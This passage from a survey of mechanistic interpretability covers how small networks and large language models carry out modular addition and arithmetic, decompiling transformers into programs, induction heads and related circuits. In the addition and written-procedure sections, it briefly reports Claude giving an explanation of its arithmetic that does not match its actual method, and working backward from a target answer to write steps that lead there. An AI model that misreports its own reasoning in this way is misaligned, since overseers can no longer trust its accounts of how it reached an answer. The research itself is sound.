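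The Pizza also places a and b on a circle, but then takes their midpoint, which is inside the circle. In the example with p = 7, 3 and 6 are at 154 and 309 degrees, and their midpoint is in the direction of 231 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This takes absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

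The Pizza's scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the correct answer's score depend on how far apart a and b are, as these four pairs with the answer 2 show (p = 7, k = 1):

| Pair | Difference | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
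| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3, 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where a little noise can put it in the wrong slice. A second circle again helps. When k = 2 the two numbers are neighbours, and the factor for the pair rises to 0.90.

Zhong and colleagues tested the prediction by removing all but one circle from each network's input weights. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

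A good fit is much stronger evidence for an algorithm when a rival algorithm fits worse. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, the Clock formula's 75% fit would have made it look like a decent but imperfect description of the network, which actually runs a different algorithm.

The structure visible in the weights can also mislead. The Pizza network had three more circles, whose spacings suited exactly the pairs the main circles handled badly. But these extra circles reached only 16.7% accuracy alone and contributed little to the final answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their contribution.

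Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from fixed to fully adjustable, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, with the Clock on certain circles and the Pizza on others.

Most of the networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along a line or a tangled curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks add for later work. So researchers cannot name the algorithm in every network that does modular addition.

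### One algorithm or several?

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its members. The ways of shuffling a pack of cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. If networks tend to find the same kind of algorithm for every group, interpretability researchers could reuse their findings instead of starting again with each task.

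In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each member of a group as a matrix and combine members by multiplying the matrices. The Clock is a special case, since a matrix can rotate a point around a circle. But Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different method that uses sets called cosets.

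In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that cosets can unify all these accounts. In modular addition, a coset consists of the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of p. When p is 6, for example, the cosets for the factor 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Cosets are useful because of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that when p is 15, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify the answer. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

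A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors that would divide the numbers into exact cosets, but a network can use approximate ones. If a neuron's activation follows a wave with frequency 11 and the modulus p is 66, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6 and 12. If p is 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, and the responses are almost identical. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and only the correct answer is near the middle of every one.

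McCracken and colleagues prove a result which implies that, for p = 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of giving every wrong answer a score at least 0.4 below the correct answer's score of 4. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. When they trained networks with different values of p, the number of frequencies grew at roughly this rate.

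McCracken and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons in the first layer of clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks with one to four layers. In most of these networks, replacing the neurons with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. With p = 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, though they used others too. This helps explain how ReLU units end up with the products that puzzled earlier researchers, because a neuron that is active for the right sets of a and b is also active for a set of answers. But McCracken and colleagues did not train networks on shuffles. Their claim about groups in general, which they present as a conjecture, combines their results with those of Stander and colleagues.

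The Clock and the Pizza share an abstract algorithm, which is to pick a few frequencies and give each one neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. They both implement it, just as quite different programs can carry out Euclid's method. McCracken and colleagues are therefore right that the earlier accounts don't conflict. For some purposes, however, the differences between the Clock and the Pizza matter more. Nobody could have predicted from the abstract description alone which pairs of numbers the Pizza network would get wrong after losing some of its circles.

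Whether a network's algorithm looks simple can depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses the Fourier transform for multiplication and reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses a few clean frequencies, as networks that add do. Earlier work had found no small set of frequencies in networks that multiply, which suggested that they used a messier algorithm. The paper attributes that result to the use of the Fourier transform for addition.

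Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3^4 and 5 is 3^5, so their product is 3^9. Because the powers repeat every six steps, 3^9 equals 3^3, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. If the network arranges the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, it can multiply them by adding their positions, as on a clock. Researchers who looked for waves in the ordinary order, 1 to 6, would see no pattern. Failing to find an algorithm in a network is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

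### Decompiling transformers automatically

All of this took years of work by people who knew the mathematics of the task. *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, describes an automatic method for turning small transformers, trained in the usual way, into programs in D-RASP, a dialect of the RASP language in which attention can be graded instead of all-or-nothing. The full paper is *Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers* (2026), which ICML 2026 lists as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

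Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer as a program. The main obstacle is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the current input. They replace that amount with a learned constant. Everything in the transformer except the attention shares and the MLP layers is then linear, so they can trace each contribution to the stream back through particular attention heads to the tokens, the positions or an MLP layer. Each of these paths becomes a variable in the program.

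The resulting program computes exactly the same function as the transformer with constant rescaling, but it can be very long. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines, while one with four layers and four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. The program is only equivalent to the transformer, and an equivalent program exists even when the weights are random.

Shortening the program provides the evidence that a transformer learned something readable. A pruning procedure replaces the information flowing along a connection with a constant and checks how much the transformer's output changes. It removes as many connections as it can while keeping the output close to the original. To avoid writing out millions of lines, it starts with connections between whole components, then separates the individual paths. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLP operations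 with simple operations from a library, such as "select the previous position" or "select the same token".

For one task, the transformer reads a string of letters and has to name the most frequent one. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer transformer for this task, which started as 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both ended up as equivalent three-line programs, which look like this in slightly simplified notation:

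```
a1 = aggregate(all positions, token)
scores = project(a1, input == output)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the letters are "cbab". With a start marker and a separator, the input has six tokens. The first line gives all six equal attention and calculates each symbol's share: one sixth for "a", two sixths for "b" and one sixth for "c". The second line uses each letter's share as the score for choosing that letter as the answer. The third line turns the scores into probabilities, and "b" has the highest.

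Other programs were nearly as simple. To copy a list in which no number repeats, such as 1, 3, 4, 2, the transformer labels each number with the one before it. After writing 3, it finds the number labelled 3, which is 4, and writes that next. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

Another transformer learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Like Tracr's counting programs, it compares each symbol's share of the tokens so far with the start marker's share, which is that of a single token because the marker occurs exactly once. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After four opening brackets, the brackets have a share of 0.8 and the marker has 0.2, so the program forbids a fifth.

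### When decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained most of the transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if some shortened program agreed with the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. Some of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting or copying, and others were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The table shows the results for the transformer that handled longer inputs best on each task:

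| Type of task | Generalized to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

They also examined additional transformers for some of the eight algorithmic tasks, and again all and only those that generalized could be turned into short programs. In one case, two transformers trained to count from one number to another differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Both were perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, the one that could be turned into a short program had 95% accuracy, and the other had 0%.

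These results support the length-generalization conjecture of Zhou and colleagues (2024) that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. This is plausible because a line such as "find the number labelled with the current one" works for a list of any length. The conjecture was about which tasks have a short program, and Huang and colleagues add that transformers that generalize often contain one. Their finding is some of the best evidence so far that ordinary training can lead a network to implement an algorithm.

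The failures are harder to interpret. Five transformers generalized well to longer formal-language strings but could not be decompiled, and in each case the problem arose when Huang and colleagues made the rescaling constant. One had learned brackets nested up to three deep, with perfect accuracy at every length. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be odd if depth three needed an unreadable algorithm. More likely, this transformer used the rescaling as part of its calculation, which the method can't represent. But when Huang and colleagues left the rescaling alone, most of the transformers that depended on it still needed many of their connections.

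The failures also differ among the three algorithmic tasks where no transformer generalized. The transformer for binary addition was right only 50% of the time even on short inputs, so there may have been no addition algorithm to find. The transformer for copying strings with repeated symbols was perfect on short inputs, so its failure is more informative.

The comparison may have been unfair to transformers that don't generalize, because a program had to match their outputs on long inputs, where they make erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the method got past the rescaling step for three of the six. It still failed for the other three, which did the task almost perfectly on short inputs, but apparently not by using a short D-RASP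 program.

### What 90% agreement leaves out

If a program agrees with a transformer on 90% of inputs, the other 10% may be the unusual inputs that someone would most like to understand. Two programs could both meet this 90% threshold and still disagree with each other on as many as 20% of inputs. Huang and colleagues also report the shortest program that meets the threshold, which favours programs close to it, and some of the deleted lines may have handled exceptions.

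The 90% figure refers only to outputs. The shortened program consists of parts of the original transformer, so its intermediate steps come from the transformer itself. But the constants that replace the deleted parts are trained to keep the outputs the same, so they could mask some of the effects of the deletions. A stricter test would also compare the program's intermediate values with the transformer's on ordinary inputs, as Palumbo and colleagues did for their 2-SAT network.

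The number of lines can also be misleading. The sorting program has five lines, but one contains a matrix with more than 22,000 entries, and another contains an MLP operation that Huang and colleagues could explain only by looking at examples. They found that the matrix favours the smallest number larger than the current one, and that the MLP operation turns this preference into a definite choice. Both can be understood, but a person had to interpret them. One of the programs for copying strings without repeated pairs has an operation that distinguishes over 4,000 combinations of three symbols.

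A second transformer for that task had learned a different program, which used only attention. The algorithm varied between transformers, as it had for modular addition, even though both programs were short and both transformers generalized.

### From recurrent networks to Python

An earlier method, MIPS, produces ordinary Python code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, designed it for recurrent networks, which carry a set of activations, the hidden state, from each item in a list to the next. MIPS works in four steps:

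1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that gets every test case right.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible, without changing what the network computes.
3. Look for clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, and label them with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that describe how the labels change, and put them into a Python loop.

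One network had learned to add binary numbers, starting from the right-hand digit. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry. If c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry so far, the program calculates

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

where a is the digit of the answer and ^ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts with 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, so with the carry it again writes 0 and carries 1. The last step writes 1, and the result is 100, or 4. This is the method that schoolchildren learn, and nobody had given it to the network.

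The change of coordinates made the code much more readable. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, in which every variable depended on several others. With this step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them. Both programs describe the same network and give the same answers, but someone who saw only the first might have thought the network had no sensible algorithm.

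For 32 of 62 tasks, MIPS produced a program that was right 100% of the time. But Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, and their preference for very small networks probably made the algorithms simpler than usual.

Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states came close to a regular grid, but noise put a few in the wrong place. A person could still guess the rule from the resulting table, but the automatic search could not, because it needed every entry to be right. In these cases the network seems to have carried out a discrete algorithm slightly imprecisely. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no discrete states to find. Such a calculation can still be readable, since the three-line D-RASP program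 for the most frequent letter also relies on continuous shares.

### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to restrict the architecture so that the trained network is easy to translate into code. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted to separate variables and discrete choices so that a fixed procedure can convert them after training. The resulting programs mostly work with categories or a limited set of values.

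Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended the idea to calculations with continuous numbers. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each layer adds new entries instead of changing the old ones. This rules out superposition in the stream. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLP layers consist of small units that usually read two numbers each and produce one. At the start of training, each unit reads weighted mixtures of entries, and these gradually sharpen until it reads specific entries.

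Zhang and colleagues then translate each part separately. They test whether each head always looks back a fixed distance, or always picks the largest or smallest number in some window. For each small MLP unit, they search for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They start from the final answer and substitute these descriptions backwards until only the input is left. Heads that matched neither pattern had little or no effect on the answer. On the discrete tasks that both methods can handle, the results were comparable to those of MIPS.

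The small units satisfy Furman's definition of a program, in which every piece reads only a few inputs, because the architecture forces them to. Training can therefore find programs of this kind on simple tasks, but an ordinary transformer has no such restrictions and might learn something else. Zhang and colleagues could get training to produce a different program for the same task by changing the restrictions.

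## Algorithms and heuristics in large language models

The small networks that researchers have decompiled each learned one task from examples with exact answers. A large language model learns from general text, where a rough guess at the next word is often nearly as useful as an exact rule. It can also store a huge number of special cases. So it isn't obvious that training on text would produce the kind of algorithm that small networks learn, even for tasks where a short algorithm exists.

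### Continuing a pattern

The best-understood mechanism in language models is the induction head, which also appeared in the small transformer that copied lists without repeats. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, an induction head finds the word labelled as coming after "Mr" and makes "Dursley" a likely next word.

As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, this takes two layers, because "Dursley" and the second "Mr" have nothing in common until a head in an earlier layer adds the label. Neither step depends on the particular words, so the same heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

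*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly, in the same short period of training when models get better at using earlier text. Nothing in the training schedule explained the timing. After the change, the models were also worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, which is the mistake an algorithm that continues earlier patterns would make. This is good evidence that the models use such an algorithm, because fewer algorithms would make that mistake than would produce the same correct predictions.

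In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on synthetic sequences to chance, while removing as many other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights stayed somewhat above chance without its induction heads, so it probably had another way of doing part of the task.

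Early work also credited induction heads with most of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task (such as "give the opposite"). They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Because some heads behave a little like both kinds, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy on 19 tasks about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more.

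Induction heads matter more for predicting ordinary text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three newer models, and removing induction heads had a larger effect later in the text. The induction algorithm is therefore real, but it does less than people first thought. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

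### Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John", and it picks the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. A simple algorithm would be to list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do roughly this:

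| Heads | What they do in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", look back at the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token and induction heads | Detect the same repeat by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Look at "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they look at |
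| Backup name movers | Start copying the name if someone disables the name movers |

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences. The lead of "Mary" over "John" was 13% smaller than in the full model. That is a good result, but the circuit failed their hardest tests of whether it included everything the model uses. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed every one after the first.

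The three-step algorithm fairly summarizes what the heads do on the study's 15 sentence templates. But a programmer would be unlikely to include two ways of detecting a repeat, or heads that work against the answer. The backup heads also make it harder to test a part by deleting it, because the model then changes which parts it uses.

### Keeping track of variables

A program also needs to track which value belongs to which variable. Feng and Steinhardt studied this in language models, using texts that say where two people live. They found that a model marks each person and the matching place with related vectors, and that swapping the vectors makes the model mix up who lives where. The vectors work rather like the labels a program uses to link a name to its value.

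*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of heads that together handle abstract patterns, such as a rule that the third word must repeat the first. Symbol-abstraction heads replace the words with variables, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads turn the predicted variable back into a word. The output of the symbolic induction heads closely resembles a function vector, so some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt found important may perform a more abstract kind of induction.

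In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer adds numbers that the input either gives directly or assigns to variables. Attention fetches the values, and the same circuit then adds them in both cases, much as a program calls one subroutine from different places.

### How language models add

Addition is a harder test than copying a name. One correct algorithm for it is to add the digits column by column from the right, carrying when a column's sum reaches ten. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for an algorithm in four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). The problems used the four basic operations and numbers short enough to be single tokens, as in 226 − 68.

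Interchange interventions showed which components affected the model's answers to arithmetic problems. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right.

Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active in subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind, although they counted a match of about 60% as enough.

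Several such rules can together pick out an answthat none of them could find alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that have a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. In the model, each neuron slightly raises the scores of the results it favours, and the model outputs the result with the highest total.

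Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with almost the same models. They found that each model represents a number with a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and four pairs of coordinates trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle of period 10 but at different points on the circle of period 100.

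To test whether the helix matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a problem such as 12 + 20, replaced the activations for 12 with the point on the helix for 36, and measured how much the model's score for 56 rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activations for 36 at the best layer. A polynomial with as many terms had 37%. They propose that the models add by rotating around the helix's circles, as in the Clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. But they could not find the step where the model combines the sines and cosines, and they say the Clock may be only one of several methods.

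A periodic pattern in a network's activations is weak evidence of an algorithm, much weaker than the interventions of Kantamneni and Tegmark. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the LSTM no better than chance.

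### 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces. To make one, the researchers:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features that are mostly inactive on any one input and often easy to interpret.
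2. Run the replacement on a single prompt, using the original model's attention patterns and adding corrections wherever its activations differ from the original's.
3. Draw a graph of which features raise or lower which others, and remove the unimportant ones.
4. Suppress or boost some of the features in the original model to check what the graph predicts.

The fourth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from Claude. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those prompts.

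For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One is approximate and goes from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other is exact but uses only the last digits, going from a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. In this account, the model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

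When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it had learned to add by predicting tokens, so there was no reason for its explanation to match its method.

The feature for "6 plus 9" covers a single pair of last digits, but it was active in a surprising range of texts, including some that contain no sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

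### Do these accounts conflict?

The three accounts overlap. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 has a period of 10, so one could describe it as a heuristic or as part of a circle. Rules about ranges, such as "between 150 and 180", resemble the approximate path in Claude and the slower-changing parts of the helix.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that heuristics and circles can be the same mechanism. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could have found the answer by rotating around that circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14 or 114, and never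 named a month.

They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in one layer. Without them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. With only these neurons left in that layer, accuracy was still 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Individually, they look like heuristics. For example, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two signals. For questions about hours, one signal is strong if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is strong if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on a circle. For 18 + 4, the arrow on the circle of period 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. So at least in this layer, the trigonometry describes the combined output of neurons that each look like a heuristic.

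This reconciliation may not extend to all arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that for dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than an unstructured fit of the same size. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. The rules for multiplication and division might follow a pattern nobody has noticed, or no pattern at all.

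However, models seem to reuse the same neurons for a given operation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of neurons in three Llama models that was active whether a problem appeared in symbols, in words or in Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the model has already begun to form the answer, so the copied activations may simply have contained it.

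Longer numbers raise a new problem, because a model writes the leftmost digit first and so needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They argue that it finds the carry by estimating a continuous quantity and rounding it down. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of each number add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If they added up to 199, the estimate should be 1.99, and a little noise could push it past 2 and make the hundreds digit wrong by one. The model's errors did cluster near such thresholds.

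This evidence comes mostly from reading information out of the final layer, so it is weaker than the interventions on Llama. If the account is right, Qwen uses a discrete variable but computes it imprecisely. On two-digit sums, Llama barely needed the carry variable that researchers had apparently found in it. Models may therefore use a carry to add long numbers but add short ones without it.

### Board games, automata and maps

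In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The network seemed to have learned the game's rules and how to track the state of the board.

A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Nikankin and colleagues note that such rules could be enough for a board game, whereas no heuristic is likely to work for every possible result in arithmetic. The two Othello findings are compatible because a variable can be real, in the sense that later layers rely on it, even if the network computes it with many separate rules.

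The word "shortcut" can mislead here, because a shortcut can still give the exact answer. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Following it one symbol at a time through 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 steps, far more than a transformer has layers. Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that a transformer can do the same job with a number of layers that only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. It can combine neighbouring symbols into a single instruction, then combine those instructions in pairs, and so on. If the symbols are presses of a light switch, for example, two presses become "no change". After ten rounds, one instruction covers all 1,000 symbols.

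This shortcut is an exact algorithm, not a heuristic, and it works for any sequence short enough for the available layers. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues' transformers actually learned often failed on sequences unlike those in training. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained to follow a series of shuffles learned either a method much like pairwise combination or a variant that first uses an easy clue to narrow down the answer.

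Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal, but the street map implied by the models' directions contained many streets that do not exist. The models also often treated two routes to the same corner differently, although both should allow the same onward journeys. Models trained on efficient routes became much less accurate when forced to take detours, while training on random walks produced a more coherent map. Vafa and other colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when they retrained it to predict forces.

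These tests measure only behaviour, so they can't reveal what steps the models use. But they do show that the models don't compute exactly the same function as a correct map.

### A long program with no general loop

A list of rules is also a program, so finding heuristics in a network does not refute the idea that it contains a program. Many spam filters were once programs of this kind. Each rule checked for something simple and added a few points to a score, and the total decided what happened to the message.

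So a bag of heuristics can satisfy the implemented-algorithm sense of "program", as well as the three senses that practically every network satisfies. The algorithm is the list of rules. The experiments on Llama support the claim that the network implements this list, because disabling a rule mostly affects the problems that rule covers. But they count against the claim that the network implements the column method.

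The short-description sense is harder to satisfy, though easier if the rules share a pattern. The 28 addition neurons share one, since each can be roughly described by its period and the remainders it responds to. Describing the whole group therefore takes far less space than a table of 10,000 sums. If thousands of rules have nothing in common, the description is still shorter than billions of weights, but it can't be much shorter than the list of rules. A researcher who understood half of such a list would learn little about the other half.

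The column method repeats one step, so it is short and works on numbers of any length. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to results between 1,500 and 1,800, so each extension of a list of such rules requires new rules.

A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, though, so it would be unfair to require a general loop inside it. A fairer test is whether the same step handles many cases. An induction head passes because it makes the same comparison at every position and for any word. The "6 plus 9" feature partly passes, since it works in sums, tables and citations but only for those two digits. The range rule barely passes. By this test, "algorithm" and "heuristic" are two ends of a scale, and language models have mechanisms all along it.

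### Procedures that a model writes out

Generating text can supply the loop that a single pass lacks. Qwen uses the same weights to produce each digit of a long sum, so writing the answer is already a loop over the digits. A model that writes out its reasoning can also put the column sums and carries into the text, where later passes can use them. The column method then describes the whole process well, even if each small addition still depends on heuristics.

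*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares the two ways of adding. When the researchers asked only for the sum, the accuracy of two models fell with the length of the numbers as a simple formula predicted, but Google's Gemini Pro's accuracy varied erratically. The researchers suspect that Gemini Pro used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt told the models to follow a digit-by-digit procedure and write down every intermediate result, the accuracy of all three followed the formula.

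A written procedure may also be unrelated to how the model got its answer. Claude explained 36 + 59 after answering, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. Steps written before an answer may not have produced it either. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a mathematical example in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and wrote steps that led there. As with activations, one can test whether the model uses the steps by changing them. If changing a carry in the text changes the final answer accordingly, the model was using what it wrote.

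Code is the clearest case. If a model writes a Python function that adds numbers of any length and a computer runs it, an ordinary program with a loop produces the result. But that program is in the model's output. Someone decompiling the weights would have to explain how the model came to write the function, which is much harder than explaining how it adds 36 and 59.

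## Superposition and distributed representations

Rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180" are fairly easy to find in a language model because each belongs to particular neurons. But a network can also use a distributed representation, spreading one variable over many neurons that each carry parts of other variables too. Some people conclude from this that networks don't compute the way programs do, and versions of that argument go back to the 1980s.

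### Symbols and patterns

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed distributed representations in 1986 (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Two years later, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that networks with such representations work below the level of symbols. An ordinary program copies and compares the symbol COFFEE as a single item. In a network, the concept is a pattern over units that stand for smaller things, such as "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can produce different patterns, so no single item recurs whenever the network represents coffee. Smolensky concluded that the equations for the units describe a network exactly, while rules about concepts describe it only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics.

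Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected, also in 1988, that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbol systems make this easy to explain, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and the procedure that builds one can build the other. If a network represented each thought only by activating units for JOHN, LOVES and MARY, it would be in the same state for both. If it had a separate unit for each whole thought, it could learn one without the other.

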